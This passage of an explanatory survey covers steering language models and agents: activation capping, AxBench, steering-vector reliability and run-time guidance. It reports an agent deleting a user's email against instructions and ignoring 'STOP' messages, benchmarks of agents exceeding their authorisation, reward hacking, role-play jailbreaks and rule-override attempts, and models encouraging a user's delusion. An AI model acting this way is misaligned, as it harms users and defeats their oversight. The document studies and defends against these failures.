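Steering constantly towards the assistant made models more resistant to jailbreaks, but Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* summary warns that it could also hurt their abilities. The researchers therefore set a minimum value, τ, for the projection and corrected the activations only when they fell below it:

h′ = h − v · min(p − τ, 0)

They call this activation capping, though in this case the "cap" is a floor.

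Suppose τ is 2.0 and the current projection is 1.2. Then p − τ is −0.8, which is below zero, so the formula subtracts −0.8v. This adds 0.8 along the axis and raises the projection to 2.0. If the projection is 2.6, then p − τ is 0.6, so the minimum is 0 and the activations don't change.

The team chose τ from the projections of 912,000 responses, most of them given in the roles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

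That floor is also close to the average projection of ordinary assistant responses, so many of them must fall slightly below it and receive a small push. Capping therefore probably acts more often than Anthropic's term "light-touch intervention" suggests.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary), with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such jailbreaks worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% reduction from those rates would still leave about 26% to 35% of them working. The researchers used the same tests to choose the layers and the floor, which may make the result look better than it is.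 They reported capping results only for Qwen and Llama.

They also replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user came to believe they had awakened Qwen's consciousness, and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen was more measured and did not encourage the delusion. In others, a distressed user withdrew from everyone else, and the uncapped model offered itself as the only companion. The capped model was still supportive but suggested talking to other people.

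These replays kept the user's messages fixed, but a real user might have responded differently to the better answers. None of the three models was a frontier model or was trained to reason before answering. Lu and colleagues say that making capping practical for real products is an open problem.

The floor may also need to be set separately for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors set on English text did not transfer to other languages in Qwen 3 32B. If a language's normal activations are below the English floor, capping would push the model constantly, even when it is behaving well. The developer of an email assistant that must reply in French should first check the floor on French text.

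### What capping can do for a directive

An office worker might spend an hour sorting invoices with the email assistant, then start writing to it about a divorce. If the assistant begins to act like a devoted friend, capping could return it to its assistant role without having interfered much with the invoice sorting. Capping, like other activation steering, also still works after the conversation is compacted. Both properties help in a long conversation, provided that the developer can access the model's internals.

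The axis represents a general assistant role and contains none of the developer's rules. A model can stay well above the floor, helpful and professional, while it deletes a contract without asking. Capping might make the model less likely to act maliciously, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether a capped model keeps to a developer's directives over a long conversation. Their instruction-following test, IFEval, uses short prompts.

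*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) brings the method a little closer to written rules. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating at the task. The researchers set a ceiling on some directions to limit unwanted content in the model's reasoning. They also set a floor on another direction to make the model refer to its specification, the document that describes how it should behave. The floor can lead the model to refer to the rules, but the model still has to find the right one and apply it.

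### The cost to role-play

A model held close to its assistant character may also be worse at playing characters that users legitimately want, such as a convincing murderer for a novelist or a rude waiter for language students to practise on. Capping works against the developer's directive when the system prompt assigns the model a role, such as a pirate captain who teaches fractions.

The research gives this objection some support. Anthropic reports that steering towards the assistant made models more resistant to role-playing prompts, and that requests for a specific literary voice were among the messages that caused drift. Turning up OpenAI's assistant feature made answers more neutral, and turning it down made them more creative. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found a similar conflict between storytelling and assistant features. Suppressing 11 of the 92 storytelling features it identified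 made the assistant step in to comment on the story, or gave the characters the assistant's mannerisms.

Lu and colleagues found that capping does not prevent role-play altogether. In the conversation about inside information, the capped Qwen still accepted the role of the broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. They included the emotional-intelligence test because they suspected that capping might weaken "soft skills", but it did not. However, none of their four ability tests measured the quality of fiction or role-play, so the scores would not have dropped if a capped model playing a murderer kept offering constructive advice.

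The floor also applies to both harmless and harmful characters. The angel is about as far from the assistant as the demon, so capping would pull both back by a similar amount. A developer whose product depends on characters could lower the floor or switch capping off for those conversations, but this would weaken protection against jailbreaks that use role-play.

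## 2025 and 2026: how steering compares with prompting, and where it fails

Activation capping may make a model worse at fiction, and other kinds of steering also have side effects. A developer might avoid these side effects by writing a better prompt instead. Panickssery and colleagues compared steering with prompting in 2023, but they tested only seven behaviours and used one-sentence prompts. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published *AxBench*, a much larger comparison in which prompting clearly outperformed steering.

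### AxBench

The researchers had two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, answer ordinary requests while including a given concept, for example by writing a poem that also refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. They took 500 concepts from a public list of features that sparse autoencoders had found in these models, and prepared 144 training examples for each concept. For the prompting test, another language model wrote a short instruction to include the concept, and the software put it before the request.

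With each method, the models answered ten requests per concept in at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, used five of the requests to pick the best strength for each concept, and scored the method on the other five. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

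score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency), or 0 if any of the three is 0

Suppose weak steering gives a good answer that leaves out the concept (0, 2, 2), medium steering gives a good answer that touches on it (1, 2, 2), and strong steering gives a ramble about it (2, 0, 1). The combined scores are 0, 1.5 and 0. An ordinary average would give the first answer 1.33, even though the steering failed.

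The table shows averages over two layers in each model. The last column shows how well each method detects the concept in a text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to activations) | 0.741 | |
| LoRA (small trained add-on weights) | 0.615 | |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
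| Difference between averages (the 2023 recipe) | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

*AxBench* counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it works by changing activations. Of the methods it counts as steering, only ReFT-r1 came near prompting, and only on the smaller 2B model. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on that model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while ReFT-r1's did not improve. The probe was among the best methods at recognising a concept but among the worst at producing one, so a vector that detects a concept well may not be a good choice for steering.

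The autoencoders did badly partly because their features had poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features using tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a strength for each feature. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with these features scored close to LoRA but below prompting. They also found that the judge gave 0 to some answers that plainly contained the concept. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than for products.

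### Methods that narrowed the gap

Some of the same researchers suspected that steering vectors had been learning the wrong objective. Earlier training only made answers containing the concept more probable. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, instead trained vectors on pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept (yᶜ) and one without (y). Their method, RePS, tries to increase

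Δ = (β / length of yᶜ) × log p(yᶜ) − (1 / length of y) × log p(y)

where p is the probability under steering. The weight β is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model finds the concept answer unlikely, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. A second term trains the opposite case. With the vector's direction removed from the activations, the ordinary answer should win.

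On Gemma 2 2B, a RePS vector scored higher than prompting at layer 10 (0.756 vs. 0.698) but lower at layer 20 (0.606 vs. 0.731). On the larger models it always scored lower than prompting, with 1.269 vs. 1.547 on Gemma 3 27B.

A year later, Heyman and Vandeputte reported the results in the first two columns below, for concepts from layer 20. A-PSR is the all-layer version of their trained steering method. HyperSteer is a separate network that generates a vector from a written description of the concept.

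| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

So steering can beat prompting on this benchmark. A-PSR scored higher because its answers included the concept more often, but on the 2B model they were noticeably less relevant to the request.

AxBench's score counts only two side effects, loss of relevance and loss of fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added tests of knowledge, maths, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They ran 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without doing more damage overall. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 points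 out of 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures.

When Yang and colleagues gave the models requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the responses often still expressed the concept, but they lost more relevance and fluency than in English. A developer whose email assistant must also reply in Italian should therefore test its courtesy vector in Italian.

### What AxBench leaves out

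AxBench tests whether a model can insert a topic into one short answer. The prompt comes right before the request, so no long conversation can weaken it and no compaction can remove it. These conditions are ideal for prompting, so the results are little evidence of whether an email assistant will still be courteous in its fortieth reply.

Many directives also forbid something or apply only under some condition, whereas an AxBench concept is meant to be added to every answer. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the concepts as narrow and unorganised, because they come from autoencoder features, and notes that the requests were sampled rather than designed to test particular concepts. The models were also trained to follow written instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. This matters little to a developer, since commercial models have had the same training.

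Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, studied somewhat longer texts. They changed the activations of only a few prompt tokens, not the generated ones, so the vector influenced the answer through attention. On AxBench this worked better than steering every token. With Qwen2.5-32B, the effect could last for about 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of text. An agent can fill a context window hundreds of times as long.

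### Vectors that fail on another model or question

Researchers often test a steering method on two or three models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, ACL 2025) tested three existing methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models did not improve, and some got worse.

One of the methods, DoLa, tries to make models more factual by comparing the last layer's probability for each token, q_last, with an earlier layer's, q_early. It favours the tokens that rose most:

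score = log(q_last / q_early)

Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital, and its last layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.45 and "Canberra" 0.35. If an earlier layer gave them 0.40 and 0.10, DoLa picks "Canberra", because its probability has risen 3.5-fold while that of "Sydney" has barely risen. But if the earlier layer gave both 0.001, DoLa picks "Sydney", which has risen 450-fold to 350-fold for "Canberra". Da Silva and colleagues found this second pattern in the models they examined, where the probabilities of right and wrong answers stayed low until some layer and then rose together.

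DoLa's original results came from the first Llama models. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised Llama 7B's score from 0.41 to 0.52. The original paper had reported 0.64 because of a scoring error. DoLa made no difference to Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, and it lowered Qwen 2 72B's score from 0.63 to 0.46.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, condense a few worked examples of a task into a vector, so the model can do the task without seeing them. On 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating words, the results varied greatly between models. None of the three methods is designed to enforce a directive, but a developer has little reason to assume that a published vector method will work on a model its inventors did not test.

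Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced, is closer to what a developer would use, but it can work on one question and fail on another with the same model. Tan and colleagues reported in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) that some behaviours could not be steered at all, and that a vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on some questions.

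Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, looked for ways to predict this. He used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. The best clues were in the training examples. Each pair of examples gives one difference d between activations, and the vector v is the average of those differences. Braun measured how well they agree:

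agreement = average of cos(d, v) over all pairs

In the toy model with two activations, if two pairs both give the difference (2, 0), then v is (2, 0) and the agreement is 1. If they give (2, 2) and (2, −2), v is again (2, 0), but it matches neither difference, and the agreement is 0.71. Braun found that steering was more reliable where agreement was high, and also where the activations for the two kinds of example were well separated along v.

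Both checks are easy to run, so a developer can do them before trying a vector on real conversations. But they rely on correlations from one older model, and good agreement does not guarantee success. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) offers a different explanation, proposing that success also depends on where the model's activations lie around the vector's axis. If this is correct, the outcome depends on the input as well as on the training examples.

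### The window of usable strengths

A steering vector must be strong enough for the behaviour to appear, but not so strong that the text is no longer good enough to use. Going past that upper limit is called oversteering. In AxBench, relevance fell with every increase in strength, for every method. At the earlier layers, even the concept score eventually fell.

In its 2024 bias tests, Anthropic found one safe range of strengths for all 29 features, but other researchers have had to set the strength separately for each vector. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) applied one strength to many features in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, and found that some produced gibberish and others had too little effect. Finding the right strength for a single vector can take hundreds of sampled answers. Bao and colleagues avoid this search by training the strength together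 with the direction. With their method, the developer tunes the training settings once per layer of a model and can reuse them for every new vector.

There can also be no steering strength that changes a model's answer without making it incoherent. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models with the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" (It is a falcon.) The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At each strength, the author counted how many answers contained "owl" and checked whether the model could still solve five simple Python problems. The smaller models had a range of strengths at which they gave the wrong answer but could still program. The larger models had no such range, because they became incoherent before they said "owl". On two more questions, tested only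 on the three smaller models, the range again narrowed as the models grew.

This small experiment used one family of models, three questions and the simplest kind of vector. It also tested an unusual use of steering, making a model state a falsehood. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make a fact harder to override than a tone of voice. A reader replied that a different method, which works through the model's weights, had shown no clear limit between 270 million and 12 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues' vectors also still worked on Gemma 3 27B when used to introduce a concept. The post gives developers a reason to retest a vector whenever they move to a larger model, but it does not show that steering in general is about to fail.

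### A model that corrects itself

Sometimes a model starts to follow a steering vector and then stops. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain things like how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated feature. Llama 3.3 70B, steered towards a feature about body positions, began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The new explanation was better, but it included Snell's law, which is about light.

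Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, which gives the headline rate of 3.8% for successful self-correction. The rate was below 1% in the other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three versions of Gemma 2. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

Size may explain the difference, but the largest of the other models had only 27 billion parameters, and the researchers could not separate size from architecture or training. They also counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that drifted back to the subject without announcing it.

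The model seems to restart mainly because of what it has written. When the researchers gave an unsteered Llama 3.3 70B an off-topic opening, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. Under steering, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases in the same test, and half of those restarts succeeded. But the model's reading of its own text does not explain everything, because the steered model stayed on the subject better after a correction than after an equally long on-topic opening supplied by the researchers.

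Self-correction was most common at steering strengths slightly below the threshold the researchers had set. With weaker steering, the model had little to correct, and with stronger steering, it repeated itself. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised successful self-correction from 3.8% to 14.8%.

A courtesy vector is less likely to meet this resistance, because courtesy fits almost any email, whereas these features were chosen to be irrelevant. But a developer who combines the vector with a system prompt should make sure the two agree. A prompt that says "be brief and stick to the point" could lead the model to treat steered politeness as a digression.

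### One vector, four tasks

People who call a direction a "courtesy vector" assume that it represents courtesy. In a 2024 note, Chris Olah of Anthropic broke this idea into two claims, that a longer vector should represent more of the concept and that the sum of two vectors should represent both concepts together.

In Hewitt's November 2026 experiments, one vector steered towards a different task at each of four strengths, which contradicts the first claim. The sum of two other vectors steered towards an unrelated task, which contradicts the second.

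A small calculation shows how one direction v can do several jobs. The layers after the steered one contain functions with bends in them, such as

b(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

The function b(x) rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and stays at 0 for larger x. Let x be the strength of the push along v. Suppose a later layer uses b(x) to make "gladly" more likely, and b(x − 2), which peaks at x = 3, to make "invoice" more likely. At strength 1 the model becomes courteous, at strength 2 the push has no effect, and at strength 3 the model talks about invoices. Someone who tested only strength 1 would call v a courtesy vector.

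Hewitt responds to the objection that his vectors are artificial by arguing that an average of many activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is artificial too. He adds that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than averages do. Two other findings make it harder to treat a vector as the model's own representation of a concept. Braun made vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, and they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into autoencoder features. The feature matching the concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, although poor feature labels could partly explain this.

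Steering can still work, because a vector doesn't have to represent a concept in order to promote it. For a small push, almost any smooth function behaves like a straight line:

score(h + αv) ≈ score(h) + α (v · g)

Here the score measures how strongly the model tends towards the behaviour, and g is the gradient, the direction in which that score rises fastest. If v · g is positive for most of the texts the model processes, adding a little of v will usually raise the score, regardless of what v might do at ten times the strength. Hewitt himself accepts that adding vectors to activations works well. But the approximation breaks down as α grows, so a developer should test a vector at the exact strength the product will use, and test it again after adding a second vector.

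### When prompting, steering or both did best

Prompting did best when the instruction was fresh, the answer was short and nobody was trying to defeat the rule. Its advantage over a simple steering vector was larger on Gemma 2 9B than on the 2B version. Prompting was also better at keeping a topic out of an answer, scoring 1.258 out of 2 on Gemma 3 27B, against 1.031 for RePS. Prompts also work better for rules with specific details, such as a number of sections.

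Steering worked better than prompting when users tried to override the rule. Wu and colleagues took 20 rules that a program can check and had users tell the model to ignore them. On Gemma 3 27B, prompting with the written rule scored 0.275 and steering with the RePS vector scored 0.734. The written rule did worse on larger models, apparently because they were also better at following the user's request to ignore it. These Gemma models received the rule and that request together in the prompt, so a model with OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training might resist better, though none of these studies tested that.

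Steering also had a slight advantage over prompting for personality traits. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and compared the results with prompting at the same level of coherence. On Llama 3.1 8B, A-PSR scored 96.4 and prompting 95.7. On Qwen2.5 7B, the scores were 83.9 and 71.6. Developers would normally want to suppress these traits, but courtesy is a similar target because it also affects the manner of the whole answer.

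For rules about format, combining steering with a written instruction worked best. Adding Heyman and Vandeputte's single-layer steering to the instruction raised compliance from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma 2 9B, and coherence barely changed. On Mistral 7B, compliance rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. These tests were all single exchanges. The DIAL experiments ran over several turns, and combining a prompt with steering also worked best there, provided that every turn restated the condition.

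## 2025 and 2026: guidance given to agents as they work

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on her Mac mini, had deleted her email against her instructions. In the posts, reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started moving her mail to the trash. A screenshot shows her sending "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within two minutes, while the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

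Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox, and that Yue called trusting it a "rookie mistake". Goldman also writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, though one command in the screenshot excluded recent mail and a list of messages to keep.

Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. This is plausible because Wang and colleagues got the same failure in 30 of 100 sessions with a nearly identical instruction. But Yue wasn't sure it was the whole cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, and thought she might have missed one. When she later asked the agent if it remembered the rule, it answered,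 "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This is weak evidence that the rule had survived compaction, because her question had just restated it.

### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised, and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum, and the agent posts the user's private code there. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three agent toolkits, for 6,864 runs in all.

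The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, effort and toolkit. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% versus 19.3%). Agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%).

The researchers built every task around a known temptation and deliberately left the forbidden action possible, so the one-in-five rate of overstepping doesn't necessarily apply to everyday tasks. But they counted only violations they had specified in advance, so they may have missed others. The tasks were also short, so the result offers little evidence about rules that fade or disappear over hours of work.

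*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 25,207 runs with 13 models and no attacker. The most common violation was collecting too much data early in the task, so forgetting is evidently not the only problem.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, toolkit, effort and subject. The result is a correlation, and the simulated user always refused proposals that went too far, but it suggests that just before an action is a good time to intervene.

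### How Strands Agents steers an agent

Strands Agents, the AWS toolkit, intervenes at that moment. Its documentation describes its steering feature as "modular prompting". The developer writes handlers that supply a rule when it becomes relevant, instead of putting every rule in the system prompt. Before each tool call, the toolkit gives the handler the tool's name and inputs, and a ledger of the agent's earlier calls and their results. If the agent tries to approve a loan and the ledger contains no income check, the handler can cancel the call and return the correction "Check the applicant's income first". Because the correction is only text, this also works with closed models.

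The loan example comes from Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, in Software Engineering Radio's *Clare Liguori on the AWS Strands SDK for AI Agents* (2026). She says that an ordinary hook has access only to the agent's next action, so it can block a dangerous command but can't check whether the agent has already verified an income. With the ledger, a handler can also catch invented inputs, for example by comparing a user ID in the pending call with the one an earlier tool returned. Liguori accepts that developers could build such a ledger themselves from ordinary hooks.

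The ledger and the handler's rules are stored outside the conversation, so compacting the conversation should not erase them. But the TypeScript version of the ledger keeps only the latest 100 calls by default, so the record of an income check could disappear in a longer session. The handler would then require a second check.

### Reminders in coding agents

Coding agents use a looser form of guidance, in which the software adds a reminder to the conversation but doesn't cancel anything. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes how this works in an agent called OpenDev. In a typical failure, an agent whose system prompt told it to run tests after every edit stopped doing so after about 20 tool calls, although the instruction was still in the context window. The developers attribute this to attention shifting to recent text, which fits what the Harvard team measured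 in Llama 2.

OpenDev checks for eight conditions, such as a failed tool call that the agent has not retried, five file reads in a row, or an attempt to finish with tasks left on the to-do list. When it finds one, it adds a short message just before the next model call. Specific messages worked better than "try again". Some agents got stuck responding to the same reminder, so the developers limited repetition, and OpenDev now sends the reminder about unfinished tasks at most twice.

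The developers found that models complied more when a reminder arrived as a user message than as a system message. They give no compliance rates, and the best choice may depend on the model. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how to add system messages partway through a conversation with Claude. Later system messages take precedence over earlier ones, and a reminder sent this way has the developer's authority rather than the user's. Pydantic AI, another agent toolkit, can send reminders at fixed intervals or when it detects a condition.

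*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders on 200 programming tasks. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, attempted each task once without reminders and once with software that could insert a reminder after any tool result. Reminders reduced errors in all four categories measured, including ignoring feedback from tools and making edits beyond the task.

But reminders take up context, and someone has to build and run the software that sends them. The team therefore trained the model to act as if it had received them. After a failed attempt, software writes the reminders that would have helped. A teacher copy of the model sees those reminders, r, while the student sees only the original history, h. Training reduces

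KL( p_student(next token | h) ‖ p_teacher(next token | h, r) )

This resembles Anthropic's context distillation, but the student learns from its own mistakes, and the order of the two distributions is reversed, which concentrates the correction on tokens the student was likely to choose. Errors fell from 446 in the original model to 222 in the trained one. Some of that improvement may come from the ordinary coding and instruction training the model also received.

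Guidance given to an agent as it works, which some researchers call "online steering", may not help at all if it is badly timed. These researchers disagree about when to give it. According to *PAUSE* (2026), some systems review the agent's work periodically and others wait for signs of trouble such as repetition, while PAUSE intervenes once, at the first edit to the source code. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) compares several ways of choosing when to intervene. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, a Qwen agent scored 65.5 without guidance. It scored slightly lower with four of the methods, between 64.3 and 65.3, and the paper's own method raised its score only to 66.5. A Gemma agent gained more, from 69.0 to as much as 73.4.

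### Messages from the user during a task

Yue noticed the problem herself and typed corrections, which the agent ignored. Several products now have explicit rules for such messages, and most of them don't stop an action already running. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that a message sent during a task normally waits until the current batch of tool calls has finished, and the model then reads it before its next step. This describes the current software, which may differ from the version Yue used. One command in Yue's screenshot carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If a single tool call ran the whole loop, a queued message would arrive after the mail was gone.

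OpenClaw also has an "interrupt" mode that aborts the task. VS Code's *Get an agent back on track* similarly distinguishes "Steer with Message", for when the current actions are safe, from "Stop and Send", which cancels the request. OpenAI warns that a mid-turn message its system has accepted is only queued, and the model may not have acted on it yet. A queued message may be lost if the connection drops. GitHub advises against sending many corrections in quick succession, because they can make the agent's work worse.

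| | What triggers it | Can it stop a pending action? |
|---|---|---|
| Strands handler | An automatic check of each tool call or reply | Yes, by cancelling it |
| Inserted reminder | A detected condition or a fixed interval | No, it only influences the next step |
| User's mid-task message | A person who notices the problem | Usually not; that takes a separate stop command |

### AWS's library test

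The most often quoted evidence for run-time guidance comes from AWS. Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed* reports a test of an assistant that renews library books. The assistant had to check that a book was not recalled, use the borrower's real card number, renew for at most 30 days, send a confirmation and stay positive throughout.

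AWS built five versions and ran each one 100 times in six scenarios. One scenario was a normal renewal. In the other five, the user asked for 90 days, tried to renew a recalled book, gave the wrong card number, asked the assistant to be rude, or only wanted to know which books they had.

| Version | Runs passed | Input tokens per run | Output tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 15.7% | 1,870 | 401 |
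| Short instructions | 82.5% | 2,329 | 430 |
| Detailed written procedure | 99.8% | 9,879 | 459 |
| Steering | 100% | 3,346 | 598 |
| Fixed workflow | 80.8% | 3,116 | 1,125 |

Without instructions, the assistant never completed a renewal correctly and passed only when the user asked for information. With short instructions, it usually failed by leaving out a step. In 43% of the 105 failed runs it did not check whether the book had been recalled, and in 40% it left out the confirmation.

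Those omissions also explain most of the failures in scenarios meant to test something else. The version with short instructions failed 36 of the 100 runs in which the user asked for rudeness, but Strands Agents reports that this version adopted the rude tone only 3% of the time. Steering could therefore improve courtesy only slightly in this test.

The fixed workflow failed 98 of the 100 runs in which the user only asked for information, because AWS had designed it for renewals. These were most of its 115 failures, and it passed 96.6% of runs in the other five scenarios. AWS acknowledges that an extra step to identify the type of request could help, but points out that mixed requests would need more steps.

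### What the 100% is worth

AWS designed the assistant, the rules, the scenarios and all five versions, and the handlers check largely the same things the evaluation scored. The post doesn't name the model, so readers can't tell whether a newer one would do as well with short instructions. The steering version also used a policy engine, which enforced the 30-day limit outside the agent. This had little effect on the comparison, since the short instructions also passed every run of that scenario.

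The gap between steering and the detailed procedure is one failed run in 600. If the two were equally reliable, that single failure could just as easily have occurred in the steering version. Even with no failures, the true failure rate p could be well above zero. The highest rate that would still produce 600 successes in a row 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^600 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.005

An assistant with a failure rate of 0.5% would make about five mistakes in every thousand requests. This estimate holds only if real requests resemble the six scenarios, which AWS repeated a hundred times each. In its training course, Strands Agents quotes the results for steering, short instructions and workflows but leaves out the 99.8%. This omission makes steering look much more exceptional than it was.

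Steering did use 66% fewer input tokens than the detailed procedure. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, the procedure costs about twice as much per run. But the procedure's text is the same every time, so the model's provider may be able to cache it. OpenDev's developers put the saving on cached text at about 88% with Anthropic's models. If that discount applied to the procedure's roughly 7,500 extra tokens, the procedure would cost slightly less than steering. It is also unclear from the post whether steering's token count includes the second model that judged tone.

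The main renewal handler is ordinary code that cancels the call until its conditions are met, so for those conditions it is a hard constraint with an explanation attached. It is only as reliable as its code, and the version printed in the post has gaps. It checks that the assistant has looked up a book's status, but not that it was the book being renewed. It compares card numbers only if the assistant has already retrieved the borrower's details, so an invented number would pass if the assistant had skipped that step. Once any book has come up as recalled, the handler blocks every later renewal. A test with several books per conversation might have exposed these problems.

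### A harder test from outside AWS

Nobody outside AWS seems to have repeated the library test. The closest independent evidence is from *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which tests its own form of run-time guidance on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The system turns the company's policy into a graph of required steps. Before the agent answers each user message, a second model finds the first step the agent has not completed and inserts a message about that step.

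The agent and the second model were both GPT-5.4. Each task ran four times and counted as a success only if all four runs succeeded. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would be expected to score about 0.41 (0.8⁴).

| | Airline | Shop | Telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.460 | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Check before the agent changes an account | 0.580 | 0.605 | 0.202 |
| PolicyGuide | 0.620 | 0.614 | 0.614 |

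PolicyGuide made a large difference for the telephone company, but the improvement for the shop was not statistically significant. Fixing a telephone fault takes a long series of diagnoses and instructions, and the agent can go wrong well before it tries to change an account. A handler that checks only important tool calls would catch such mistakes too late or not at all. AWS's renewal handler has the same limitation, since it runs only when the assistant tries to renew a book.

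A detailed procedure in the prompt is also not always enough. When Kang and colleagues put the same graph in the agent's system prompt and removed the second model, the airline score was 0.480, barely above the score with no guidance. On a smaller set of shop tasks, the score fell from 0.575 to 0.350. These procedures were more complicated than the one for renewing a book, and a graph may be harder for a model to follow than AWS's written steps.

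Guidance improved the agent but did not make it dependable. For the telephone company, the agent reached the right outcome and followed every required step in 56.2% of guided runs, compared with 17.5% of unguided ones. The guidance cost about $0.40 per conversation. PolicyGuide cancels only the first unauthorised change after each user message, so the change goes through if the agent immediately tries again.

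### Guidance for the email assistant

A handler could have stopped Yue's agent even after compaction if it checked the right calls. The screenshot shows the agent searching and deleting mail through general terminal commands, which a handler that checked only for a tool called "delete_email" would have missed. For deletions, the handler should pause for a person's approval instead of sending the agent a correction, because the agent cannot give that approval itself.

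Run-time guidance works better for courtesy because the judging model can identify a specific problem, such as the second sentence blaming the customer, and the assistant can revise the email before sending it.

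## June 2026: steering vectors as a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard meant to make some answers less useful without telling the user, whereas a Strands handler that cancels a tool call sends the agent a message explaining why. Anthropic named steering vectors as one possible method for the safeguard. AI researchers protested, and Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days.

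### The paragraph in the system card

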